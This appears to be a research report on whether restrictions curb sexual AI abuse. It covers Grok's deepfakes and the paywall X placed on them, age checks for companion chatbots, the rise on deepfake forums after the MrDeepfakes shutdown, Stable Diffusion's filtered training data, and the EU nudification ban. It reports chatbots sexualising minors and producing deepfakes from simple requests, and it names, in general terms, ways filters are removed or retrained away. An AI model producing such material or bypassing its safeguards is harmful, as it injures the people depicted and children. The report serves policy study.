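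Blaming users is a weak defence for the period before Grok had safeguards. A company can fairly blame people who use tricks to defeat a filter, but AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests worked. X also published the results from an account it controlled.

Critics saw the paywall as a way of profiting from abuse. AI Forensics wrote that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability", and an audit of 43 incidents that Fontana and colleagues cite reached the same conclusion. The criticism seems fair for the first few days. If X could identify the requests as dangerous enough to restrict, it could have switched image editing off for everyone while it built a filter. Instead, it kept the tool available to people who would pay for it.

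This argument is less convincing after mid-January, when X was refusing many of the same requests from paying users. A paywall can also earn money and still reduce harm, as this one probably did. The lasting problem is that X now has an incentive not to ban abusers, because it loses a subscription each time. But nine people made a fifth of the deepfakes in the Delft sample, and banning them would have cost X a trivial amount of income.

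### Where the investigations stand

By early December 2026, no major regulator had published a figure for how much abuse the restrictions prevented, and the two largest European cases were unfinished.

In the United States, California's attorney general began investigating xAI on 14 January. Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in November. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that both states accuse the company of misleading consumers about Grok's safety and of deliberately giving it weak safeguards to attract users. Virginia says the company saw "a market opportunity for more profits". No court has yet tested these allegations, and X has responded with a long public statement about protecting children. Three teenagers in Tennessee have also sued. According to Clubic, SpaceX estimated the legal risks connected with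 Grok at more than €460 million when it prepared to sell shares to the public.

Canada has come closest to a verdict. Its privacy commissioner ruled in June that the deepfakes had broken Canadian privacy law and that the company's changes did not go far enough, according to *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (Karadeglija, 2026).

On 26 January, the European Commission opened a formal case to examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its service, which the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to do in advance (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread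 of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The case was still pending when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December, in the week that an EU ban on nudification tools took effect. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed the ban more than it needed to enforce the Act.

Ofcom's case is also still open. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records that Ofcom planned to run its own audit of Grok on X in February and March, using researcher-controlled accounts. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) gives no audit results on how often Grok complied with abusive requests. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, which include intimate image abuse, and to its handling of reports and complaints. It has not issued a provisional decision. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue,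 whichever is greater.

British law, like X's paywall, left a gap around the standalone Grok service. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act mainly covers content that users share with each other or find through a search engine. Ofcom therefore could not investigate illegal images that people made in standalone Grok, where AI Forensics had found the most explicit material. Since 6 February it has been a crime in Britain to create or request such an image, wherever the user does it, but that law targets users. The country's data protection regulator may be able to act against the company, because it is investigating whether X and xAI built in adequate safeguards.

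## Do age limits protect minors from sexual chatbots?

An age limit can only protect minors whom a service recognises as minors. In the summer of 2026, ChatGPT refused sexual role-play with testers who had registered as teenagers, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*. But it never moved testers who had registered as adults into its teen mode, even when they said they were 13. Nobody has published a count of sexual exchanges between minors and chatbots before and after a company introduced an age limit. The best evidence of how people respond to age checks comes from pornography sites.

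### What prompted the limits

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that set rules for the company's chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. The rules let the chatbots have romantic or sensual conversations with children, according to Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025). Computing's *Meta’s AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors* reported that Meta confirmed the document was authentic. Meta withdrew the passages after Reuters raised them. The day after the Reuters report, US Senator Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, objecting that the company had retracted the rules only once they became public (*Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, 2025).

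The document shows what Meta allowed its chatbots to do, but not how often they did it. It also shows that knowing a user's age is not enough to protect minors, because Meta's rules would have let a chatbot flirt with a user it had correctly identified as a child.

Other evidence came from adults posing as minors. ParentsTogether Action (2025), an American campaign group, and its partner Heat Initiative spent 50 hours talking to 50 Character.AI chatbots through accounts registered to children. They logged 669 harmful interactions, or one every four and a half minutes. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI chatbots a child safety risk, parental groups report*, the accounts gave ages from 13 to 17, and the total includes manipulative, violent and racist exchanges as well as sexual ones. The testers were campaigners looking for harm, so an ordinary teenager might encounter less of it.

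Character.AI replied that the accounts should have triggered its stricter version for minors, according to Newser's *AI Celeb Chatbots Engaged in Risky Chats With Teens*. This is a poor defence, because either the stricter version was on and allowed the exchanges, or the company had failed to switch it on for users who gave a child's age.

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, worked with psychiatric experts at Stanford to test Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other companion apps. *AI Companions Decoded* (Common Sense Media, 2025) concluded that nobody under 18 should use them. The group's Robbie Torney told the US Senate that the tests used accounts modelled on teenagers and covered self-harm, eating disorders and dangerous advice as well as sexual content (Torney, 2025). The group's ratings combine the severity and likelihood of each harm, so they can't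 be compared with the count of 669.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death of her son Sewell Setzer III, who killed himself at 14 after months of intimate conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. The lawsuit described those conversations as grooming and sexual abuse and blamed the platform for his death, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*. Character.AI had presented its service as safe for users aged 13 and over.

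### How a service judges a user's age

Age assurance means any method of estimating or checking a user's age. Chatbot companies mainly use four:

- **Declared age.** The user types in a date of birth. This costs almost nothing, but a child can give a false one.
- **Prediction from behaviour.** A program looks for patterns typical of minors. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists the topics people discuss, the times of day they use the service and how long the account has existed.
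- **Face estimation.** The user shows their face to a camera, and a program estimates their age from it. The user needs no document, but people of the same age can look years apart.
- **Identity documents.** The user uploads a passport or driving licence, often with a selfie to show that it is theirs. This gives an exact date of birth, but it also creates a sensitive record.

*X-rated Compliance Theater* (Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari, 2026) describes further methods that adult websites in Europe can use, including government digital identities, credit cards and tickets that shops sell after checking a buyer's age. Regulators disagree about which methods are good enough. German, French, British and EU guidance all accept documents and face estimation, but of the four, only Britain's also accepts evidence from a phone number or email account. The researchers found weaknesses across the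 methods they tested, including some that cheap, widely available attacks could exploit.

OpenAI applies teen protections to anyone who gives an age under 18 or whom its software predicts to be under 18. Adults misclassified as minors can verify their age by sending a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. Most adults don't have to prove their age under this system, but a child whom the software classifies as an adult may never be checked.

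### Where to set the threshold

Any method that estimates age will make mistakes, so the company has to choose between letting in more minors and blocking more adults. In its 2024 *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that the best program for estimating age from faces was off by about three years on average on visa photographs.

If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the person's true age, an average error of three years means a standard deviation of about 3.8 years. The table shows what would then happen if a service admitted only people who appeared to be at least 18, 21 or 25.

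| | Must look 18 | Must look 21 | Must look 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-year-olds let in | 21% | 6% | Under 1% |
| 17-year-olds let in | 40% | 15% | 2% |
| 20-year-olds turned away | 30% | 60% | 91% |
| 30-year-olds turned away | Under 1% | 1% | 9% |

If an age-estimation program admits everyone it judges to be 18 or older, two in five 17-year-olds get in. Raising the threshold to 25 stops nearly all of them but also turns away nine in ten 20-year-olds, who would then need another way to prove their age. These figures assume that the program's errors follow a bell curve. Real errors fit that pattern less neatly, and a program may be less accurate for some groups of people or with a poor camera.

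Predicting age from behaviour involves the same choice. ChatGPT misjudged users' ages more than 10 per cent of the time, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026). Axios does not say how often it took minors for adults and how often it took adults for minors, though the two mistakes have very different consequences.

If 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to minors and an age-detection program is wrong about 10 per cent of each group, it leaves 10 minors in the adult version and puts 90 adults in the teen version, where they make up half the users. If a stricter setting missed only 2 per cent of minors but misjudged 30 per cent of adults, 2 minors would get the adult version and 270 adults would get the teen version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults have complained about being classed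 as teens. Minors who get the adult version have less reason to complain, so a company that relied on complaints would hear mostly about the misjudged adults.

### What the companies changed

Character.AI went furthest, announcing in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit over the following weeks. Teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with its characters. The company cited questions from regulators, and Fortune (2025) noted that it also faced several lawsuits and was one of seven companies in a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into chatbots and children.

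This limit stops teenagers from starting open-ended conversations, so it doesn't depend on a filter recognising sexual messages, but it works only if the company identifies the user as a teenager.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Two days later, a group of state attorneys general filed a notice telling the court that any sale had to address child safety, age checks and privacy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that the notice reserved the states' right to object but was not itself an objection. Forty attorneys general joined the notice, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026).

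In early December a buyer won the platform at auction, subject to the court's approval. Character.AI announced that the service would keep running and that the accounts and data of under-18s would not pass to the buyer. This excludes minors who gave their real age, but the accounts of teenagers who registered as adults would still transfer.

After the Reuters report, Meta restricted teenagers to AI characters focused on education and creativity, blocking their access to characters such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl". According to The Decoder (2025), a spokesperson admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate and called the new limits "interim changes". In January 2026, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to all its AI characters until a new version was ready.

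OpenAI wanted age checks partly so that it could loosen restrictions for adults. Its *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) said that identifying teenagers would let the company "treat adults like adults", and OpenAI planned to offer erotica to adults who verified their age. In March it shelved that plan indefinitely. Android Authority reported that staff worried about unhealthy attachments to chatbots and about exposing minors to sexual content, and investors also objected. According to Axios, Grok's production of illegal images had alarmed investors. By September the plan had no launch date and ChatGPT still limited erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

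OpenAI's delay in launching an adult version of ChatGPT makes its errors in judging users' ages less harmful. While ChatGPT restricts erotica for everyone, a 14-year-old mistaken for an adult gains access to little sexual content. If OpenAI launched the adult version, the same mistake would give that child access to all the erotica it allows.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections it switches on automatically for users it believes are under 18. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chatbot should not use romantic language with these users or imply that it has feelings.

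### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots. When a company knows a user is a minor, it must tell them they are talking to an AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

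The law has two large gaps. First, its duties towards minors depend on whether the company knows a user is a minor, so a company that never checks ages has fewer duties. Second, its rule on sexual content covers only images and direct encouragement of sexual conduct, which leaves out much of the romantic or erotic role-play that prompted the limits.

Australian industry codes in force since March 2026 require companies whose companion chatbots can produce sexually explicit material to check that users are adults before giving them access to that material. Companies that break the codes risk fines of up to A$49.5 million.

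Many American states require age checks for pornography, but those laws are poorly suited to chatbots. Twenty-five states had such laws in force by January 2026, and the Supreme Court upheld Texas's law 6–3 in June 2025, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). Louisiana's law, the model for many others, applies to websites where more than a third of the content is pornographic. A general-purpose chatbot that sometimes writes erotica would probably fall below that threshold.

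Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues that voluntary commitments are not enough and that chatbot companies should have a broader legal duty to take reasonable care of their users. Such a duty could cover harmful role-play that a list of banned outputs leaves out, but companies would have to wait for courts to decide what care is reasonable.

### The same test, before and after

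Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT on accounts registered to teenagers from 13 July to 17 August 2026. It ran the same prompts again from 25 August to 28 September, after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. The two rounds used more than 4,000 prompts in total.

ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play in both rounds, a much better result than campaigners got from Character.AI in 2025. But the new product doesn't explain this result, because ChatGPT was already refusing such requests before the launch. The test also doesn't compare having an age limit with having none, because the accounts in the earlier round belonged to declared teenagers, who already had some protections.

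Less explicit requests got through. ChatGPT turned down "I want to kiss you", but when testers asked "Are you cheating on me?" it answered as if it were their partner. The filter seems to have blocked openly romantic statements but not questions that assumed a relationship. ChatGPT responded in much the same way to accounts registered to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds.

Common Sense Media also tested whether ChatGPT could detect a child who had lied about their age. Testers opened several accounts with a stated age of 19 and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, in more than 160 conversations. They mentioned puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged their age, but OpenAI's system never moved the accounts into teen mode.

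This is hard to reconcile with an error rate of only a little over 10 per cent. If the system missed one minor in ten at random, it would miss three out of three only once in a thousand tries. The testers' accounts may have been unusually hard to classify because they were new, and OpenAI uses an account's age as a signal. The system might also have caught them after a month. Even so, a child could have many conversations in a week, and the relevant fact was already in the text of the conversation.

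Fowler (2026), writing for Common Sense Media in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, wants OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until its protections work. Children could easily evade that restriction under the present age checks. Those who had lied about their age would keep their access, and those who had been honest would have a reason to start lying. Fowler also suggests stronger age checks before a user gets in, which would address this problem more directly. Common Sense Media campaigns for tighter limits and ran all its tests from the San Francisco area, but it let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors, and its report credits ChatGPT with what it did well.

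### Do teenagers stop, or go elsewhere?

An age limit could affect many teenagers. In Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions*, 72 per cent of teenagers said they had used an AI companion at least once and 52 per cent said they used one regularly. Only 37 per cent of parents knew that their teenager used AI, Torney told the Senate, so limits that parents must switch on will miss many families.

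These surveys can't show whether the limits changed anything. The group's 2026 survey found that 67 per cent of children aged 9 to 17 had used AI chatbots, but it included younger children and covered chatbots of every kind, so the difference between 72 and 67 per cent doesn't show that use fell. Surveys of the same age group about the same apps before and after November 2025 would have been far more useful. They would also have needed to cover rival apps, since a teenager who lost access to Character.AI could have moved to one with weaker rules.

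Pornography sites offer better data on movement. Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, studied Google searches in American states that began requiring age checks. They compared each state with a "synthetic control", a statistical estimate of how searches there would have developed without the law, which they based on states that had not adopted one. Over the three months after the laws took effect, they found these changes:

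| Google searches for | Change |
|---|---|
| Pornhub, which complied or left the state | −51% |
| XVideos, which did not comply | +48.1% |
| VPNs | +23.6% |
| "Porn" | +4.3% |

The fall and the rise are percentages of different starting points, so they don't necessarily cancel out. If both sites had begun with 100 visits, the total would have dropped from 200 to about 197. If XVideos had begun with only 50, the total would have dropped from 150 to 123, or 18 per cent. Lang and colleagues think that people probably looked at less pornography overall, but mainly responded by switching to sites without checks. The small rise in searches for "porn" may come from people looking for a replacement.

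Searches are a reasonable stand-in for visits. The earlier version of the study, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), compared searches with traffic estimates and found correlations of 0.84 for Pornhub and 0.81 for XVideos, where 1 would be a perfect match. But Google's figures don't separate minors from adults, who make many of these searches, so a drop could reflect teenagers giving up or adults refusing to upload a passport.

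The Phoenix Center, an American think tank, argues that minors are especially good at using VPNs, so the laws may obstruct adults more than children. The search data can't show whether this is true either.

Most of the 51 per cent fall shows the effect of Pornhub blocking whole states, which is harsher than checking ages. The site checked ages in Louisiana, which had a system that confirmed a user was over 18 without revealing much else. In nearly all the other states, it blocked everyone, including adults.

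Sexual chatbots, like pornography sites, have competitors, so an age limit that only some of them adopt gives users a reason to switch. But users who left Character.AI would lose a particular character and their history of conversations with it. Attachment to that character might make some teenagers less willing to accept a substitute and others more determined to get back in. VPNs should be less useful for evading a limit that a company applies everywhere, because hiding a user's location doesn't change the age on their account.

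Researchers could test this by comparing searches for rival companion apps before and after Character.AI's cut-off on 25 November 2025, as Lang and colleagues did for XVideos. But Character.AI applied the limit to every state at once, so there would be no unaffected states for comparison, and the searches wouldn't reveal anyone's age. To follow teenagers specifically, researchers would need app-use records from families who had agreed to share them.

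## Do bans and shutdowns reduce abuse or move it elsewhere?

MrDeepfakes, a forum for sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed a bill against publishing such images. Activity on three other forums that researchers studied did not fall afterwards, and on several measures it rose. Some other bans have worked better, and at least one AI company made a model much less useful for creating sexual images by changing its training.

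People who doubt that bans work expect displacement, meaning that abuse moves from the restricted service to another. All of it can move only if substitutes exist, users know about them, and switching is easy.

Sexual deepfakes come close to meeting these conditions. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that the research firm Graphika found 34 providers of AI-made intimate images, whose websites drew more than 24 million visitors in September 2023. The services are easy to hear about, because spam links to them on other platforms had increased by more than 2,000 per cent since the start of that year. Many forums where people trade the images are free, and users of 4chan, one of the best known, post anonymously. Some other kinds of abuse meet the conditions less well. A teenager attached to one companion character can't take it to a rival app, and someone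 who wants to humiliate a woman in front of her followers on X gains less from posting on a forum that those followers never visit.

Displacement can also be partial. Suppose a site with 1,000 abusive posts a week closes, and the people behind 700 of them keep posting at the same rate on other sites. The total falls by 300 posts a week, even though abuse on the other sites rises. A rise on those sites therefore does not by itself show that the closure failed.

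### A law and a shutdown, one week apart

The TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes people who publish intimate images without consent and requires platforms to remove the images within 48 hours of a victim's request. The House passed it on 28 April 2025, and it became law on 19 May. MrDeepfakes shut down on 5 May, saying a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn service.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) treated the vote and the closure as a single shock. The Princeton researchers collected posts from November 2024 to September 2025 on 4chan and two other forums, which they call Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. All three have sections for ordinary pornography and sections for sharing or requesting deepfakes.

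The researchers built a synthetic control, as Lang and colleagues did for searches in states with age checks, but made theirs from the other sections of each forum. Suppose that until April the weekly number of posts in a deepfake section closely matched a weighted average of two other sections, 70 per cent from one and 30 per cent from the other. The researchers would keep calculating that average after April and use it as a forecast. If the forecast was 1,200 posts one week and the deepfake section had 1,900, the gap would be 700.

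To check whether gaps like this were unusual, they then pretended that the shock had hit each ordinary section in turn. For every section, they compared how far it differed from its forecast after the shock with how far it had differed before. If the shock had made no difference, a deepfake section would have a 1-in-27 chance, or about 4 per cent, of ranking first among the 27 sections.

| Section | Measure | Average weekly gap | Rank |
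|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and AI | New posts | +737.1 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, fakes and AI | Newly active contributors | +111.2 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | New posts | +102.7 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11.1 | 1st of 56 |
| Website B, fakes | New posts | +17.0 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | New posts | −64.8 | 8th of 48 |
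| 4chan, adult requests | New posts | +3,294.2 | 1st of 10 |

The section on Website A averaged about 1,500 posts a week over the study, so the gap of 737 is about half its weekly average. The gap in Website B's AI section is about a ninth of its weekly average. The other two results for Website B are not statistically significant.

The 4chan result may matter most to people who are not famous. The researchers read the text of 1,000 posts that opened threads in the requests section, and 86.1 per cent asked for a sexual deepfake. Users often described the target as a girlfriend, wife, co-worker or classmate, and other users made the picture for them. But the statistical evidence is weaker here. With only ten sections to compare, even a first-place ranking would happen by luck one time in ten. An incident also took 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the House vote.

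### What the study can and cannot separate

The vote and the closure came seven days apart, and the study counts posts by the week, so either could have caused a change that began in early May. The vote may also have led to the closure, if the service provider dropped MrDeepfakes because of the coming law, though nobody has confirmed this.

The study also came too early to test the law's main tool, a removal process that platforms had until May 2026 to set up. The data end more than seven months before that deadline, and the researchers found no sign of takedowns on any of the three forums. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore measured how people responded to the prospect of enforcement, which did not deter them on these forums.

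Enforcement may be difficult on such sites. Website A seems to ignore removal requests, and its domain and hosting records point to Belize. 4chan accepts them, but its posts disappear within days, so a picture may have been copied and deleted before anyone acts on a complaint.

On Website A the rise began in mid-March, about six weeks before the vote. Users may have expected the law, since the Senate had already passed it. They may also have reacted to Britain's Online Safety Act, which set websites a deadline of 16 March to assess their risks from illegal content. When the researchers moved the start of the shock to that date, the average gap was similar, at 763 posts a week.

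Better software could also explain part of the rise. New AI video models spread during 2025, and they would have increased posts in the AI sections without affecting ordinary pornography, which would make the forecasts too low. Website A's deepfake section was growing fast even without the gap. It received about 75,000 posts in the study period, and the gap accounts for about 17,000 of them (737 × 23 weeks). The other 58,000 are about twice as many as the section had ever received before then. On Website B, the "AI-generated" label can also cover pictures of people who don't exist, and users may have changed which labels they chose.

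These problems make it hard to say how much of the rise the shock caused, but they cast less doubt on the finding that activity did not fall. The study did not measure the activity that ended with MrDeepfakes, but the site had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. The gap on Website A alone is more than five times as large. Posts on the two sites are not equivalent, because MrDeepfakes specialised in videos, and it may have been busier than average near the end, but a fall in the combined total still looks unlikely. On the same estimate, people leaving MrDeepfakes probably account for only a small part of the increase, so displacement may be less important than overall growth.

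### After other bans

MrDeepfakes was itself a product of displacement, opening a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes community in 2018. It grew far beyond a discussion group. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also compare their results with what happened after Congress passed two laws against sex trafficking that year. Two large sites for sex adverts closed within two weeks. Zeng, Danaher and Smith found no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women, and within months offshore sites had more adverts and more visitors.

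Other bans did reduce abuse. Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied Reddit's 2015 closure of two communities, one devoted to insulting fat people and the other to insulting Black people. Many members left Reddit, and those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80 per cent. The communities they moved into did not become noticeably more hateful. This is good evidence that the ban helped Reddit, but the study could not follow the people who left.

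Horta Ribeiro had earlier followed two other Reddit communities, one of Trump supporters and one of "incels", to the websites they set up after Reddit acted against them. Both communities had fewer posts, active users and newcomers on the new sites. The Trump supporters who moved also became more hostile.

These results may differ from the deepfake study's because the users wanted different things. A hate community on a large network gains members who come across it while browsing, and it loses that traffic when it moves to a separate website. Someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate can switch to any other forum that supplies one.

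### When developers and model-sharing sites change course

Banning a forum leaves its members' software available. Changing the software could have a wider effect, because many forums and nudification sites depend on the same few models. Kamachee and colleagues compare two image generators from 2022. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers, removed sexual images from the training data and filtered both requests and results. Some users still generated sexual images with it, but the researchers know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make deepfakes of particular people. Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion with a filter that users could easily switch off, and versions of that model became standard tools for making sexual deepfakes.

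Stability AI then ran something close to an experiment. It filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022. After users complained, it seems to have gone back to training on such images for the next generation, SDXL. The researchers searched Civitai, the most popular website for sharing models adapted to make sexual content, for material from each generation:

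| | Stable Diffusion 1 | Stable Diffusion 2 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective filtering of training data | No | Yes | Apparently not |
| Search results for sexual images | Over 179,000 | 128 | 300,000 or more |
| Adapted models tagged as sexual | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Sexual models per 100 others | 49 | 20 | 69 |

Stable Diffusion 2 was also unpopular for harmless uses, so its filter may not explain all of the fall from 179,000 results to 128. The ratios imply that it had about 930 non-sexual adapted models, compared with about 76,000 for its predecessor. Relative to non-sexual models, sexual models fell by about 60 per cent. The filter's true effect could be larger, because the filter may have caused some of the unpopularity.

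The comparison also doesn't show that fewer people made sexual images overall. The old version was still available, and one Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned the new one because it could not make such content. A filter can therefore prevent abuse of one model while abusers keep using an older one. Most of the images counted may also show invented people, since the searches did not distinguish deepfakes from other sexual content.

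Video models show a similar pattern. Among ten popular open-weight families, Stable Video Diffusion and Alibaba's Wan 2.x made up 86 per cent of search results in three sexual communities on Reddit. Wan accounted for 94 per cent of the sexual videos on Civitai and 91 per cent of the others, so its general popularity explains most of its lead there. Alibaba's technical report has one sentence on filtering sexual material. Kamachee and colleagues asked all ten developers about their safeguards, and only the makers of CogVideoX replied, briefly.

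Keeping a model on company servers does not make it safe if the company neglects it. Grok ran on xAI's own machines throughout the deepfake episode, and Vergnolle cites a report that its safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Many users adapt a general image model with a small add-on file that lets it reproduce one person's face. In May 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai banned models designed to reproduce real people, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies. The news site 404 Media called the ban a "major blow" to the trade in non-consensual AI pornography.

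Users responded by saving more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploading them to Hugging Face, a much larger general-purpose site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's rules also prohibited sexual content made without consent, but some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. This clearly shows displacement, but not how complete it was, because the number saved can't be compared with the number that disappeared. New users may also have had more trouble finding what they wanted, because on Hugging Face they had to know what to search for, while on Civitai they could browse models alongside instructions and sample pictures.

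Bans on models are also harder to enforce than bans on finished pictures, because a model's name may not show its purpose. In May 2026 the researchers searched both sites for words such as "undress", "teen" and "realistic" and found over 29,000 models. Many of these may be harmless, since "realistic" also describes a lot of ordinary image software.

### Open-weight models and marginal risk

Nearly every restriction described so far depends on a company that controls access to the model, and someone who runs an open-weight model at home bypasses that company. Users can remove some filters by editing one line of code. Even a model that knows little about nudity can learn to generate it if a user trains it further on sexual images.

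Developers can still make that retraining harder by filtering the training data or by "unlearning", which alters a finished model to suppress a capability. Current unlearning methods are often easy to undo, but one that Kamachee and colleagues describe withstood up to 2,500 steps of retraining on sexual images. That would stop a casual user and delay a skilled one, who can then share the retrained model with everyone else, so the delay may protect people for only a short time.

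People who defend the release of such models often argue from marginal risk. This is the harm a release adds to what people could already do without it:

marginal risk = harm if the model is released − harm if it is not

If users would make 1,000 deepfakes with a new model and would have made 950 of them with older tools, the model's marginal risk is 50 deepfakes. Banning the model would prevent those 50 and displace the other 950, which users would make with other software.

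The idea is useful because it keeps people from blaming a new model for everything its users do. It also explains why Stable Diffusion mattered so much in August 2022. Before then, making a convincing fake took editing skill or awkward software, and the new model made it much easier.

But marginal risk can mislead when many companies use it at once. Suppose ten open-weight models are equally good at making deepfakes. The marginal risk of each is close to zero, because the other nine would still be available without it, yet the ten together may cause nearly all the harm. Every developer could truthfully say that its model adds almost no risk. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and warn that it gives companies an excuse to compete by dropping safeguards.

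They also argue that small obstacles matter even when determined people can get past them, and compare this to online piracy. Pirated films remain available to anyone who looks hard enough, but research they cite found that removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with few technical skills, who may give up as easily as casual pirates do.

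This argument is persuasive for nudification apps and chatbots, which people may try on a whim. It is weaker when someone else makes the image. On 4chan, a teenager who can't run a model can post a classmate's photo and wait for a volunteer, so one skilled user with an open-weight model can serve many unskilled ones. Piracy also differs because its customers can be satisfied by a legal alternative, while there is no legal alternative to a fake nude of someone who would not consent.

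### Blocking a chatbot in a whole country

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 because of the deepfakes on X, and Malaysia blocked it the next day. Both restored access within a month, after X gave assurances about its safeguards. Internet providers usually enforce such blocks by refusing to connect users to a service's address, but users can get around this with a VPN.

The effect of these two blocks on abuse is very hard to isolate because X introduced its own paywall and safeguards the same week. A block in Malaysia can also only stop people there from using Grok, not someone in another country from using it to undress a Malaysian woman in a photo. The blocks' greatest effect may have been to put pressure on X, although X was also facing investigations in several larger markets at the time.

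Italy's earlier block was instead over privacy and the lack of age checks. In March 2023 the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI cut off users in Italy for about four weeks, then restored access with new privacy options and a step that asked users to confirm their age. The resulting changes to the product may have been more useful than the weeks without it.

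Two economists, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, compared programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries after Italy blocked ChatGPT. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Use of tools for getting round internet blocks rose at the same time. Some programmers probably used these tools to regain access to ChatGPT, while others may have gone back to working without it. The study didn't cover abuse, but it suggests that a national block delays people with technical skills by days at most.

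Some website owners help visitors evade national rules. The administrators of Website B told users that the site would comply with Britain's age-check requirements, but encouraged them to use a VPN.

### The EU ban on nudification tools

The European Union has tried to avoid the weakness of a national block by banning a type of product across 27 countries. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to the AI Act, and both have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that make or alter realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without the person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that make child sexual abuse material.

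The prohibition concerning adults covers less than the public argument about Grok did. It applies to material that shows a person's genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks or exposed female breasts, or that shows the person in sexually explicit activity. It does not cover realistic pictures of partly undressed people that show none of these. Most requests to "put her in a bikini" would therefore be allowed under it, as would many of the bunny suits and latex outfits users requested after X added safeguards. A request to make a woman's dress transparent could be prohibited, depending on the result.

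A company breaks the rule if it offers a system intended to make such material. This should cover an app advertised as a way to undress people. If a company says its app works only with consent, it must have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent.

General-purpose chatbots come under a different test, because their makers don't intend them for this. Such a chatbot is prohibited only if two things are true:

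- It can be expected to produce the banned material, and users can make it do so repeatedly.
- Its maker has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this and to correct any misuse that people observe or report.

The European Union lists measures that might be adequate, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, limiting use, and acting on complaints. To be adequate, measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. They must also account for foreseeable workarounds that don't require significant technical changes to the system.

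A chatbot that produces one banned picture after a long and ingenious attack would thus probably remain legal, provided its maker responded. Grok in early January would have been at greater legal risk wherever it produced actual nudity, because simple requests worked and users could repeat them. Cases between these two are harder to judge. In the Delft study, about 3 per cent of conversations in which Grok made an image still produced a sexual deepfake after X's changes. The law sets no percentage at which safeguards become inadequate, and many of those pictures may have shown people wearing too much for the ban to apply.

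Whether the developer of an open-weight model complies with the law depends largely on what counts as a significant technical change. Deleting one line of code to disable a filter hardly seems significant, so a developer that relied on such a filter might be breaking the law. Retraining a model on thousands of sexual images seems much more significant. Under the rules, what corrections are reasonable also depends on how the developer released the model, since nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded.

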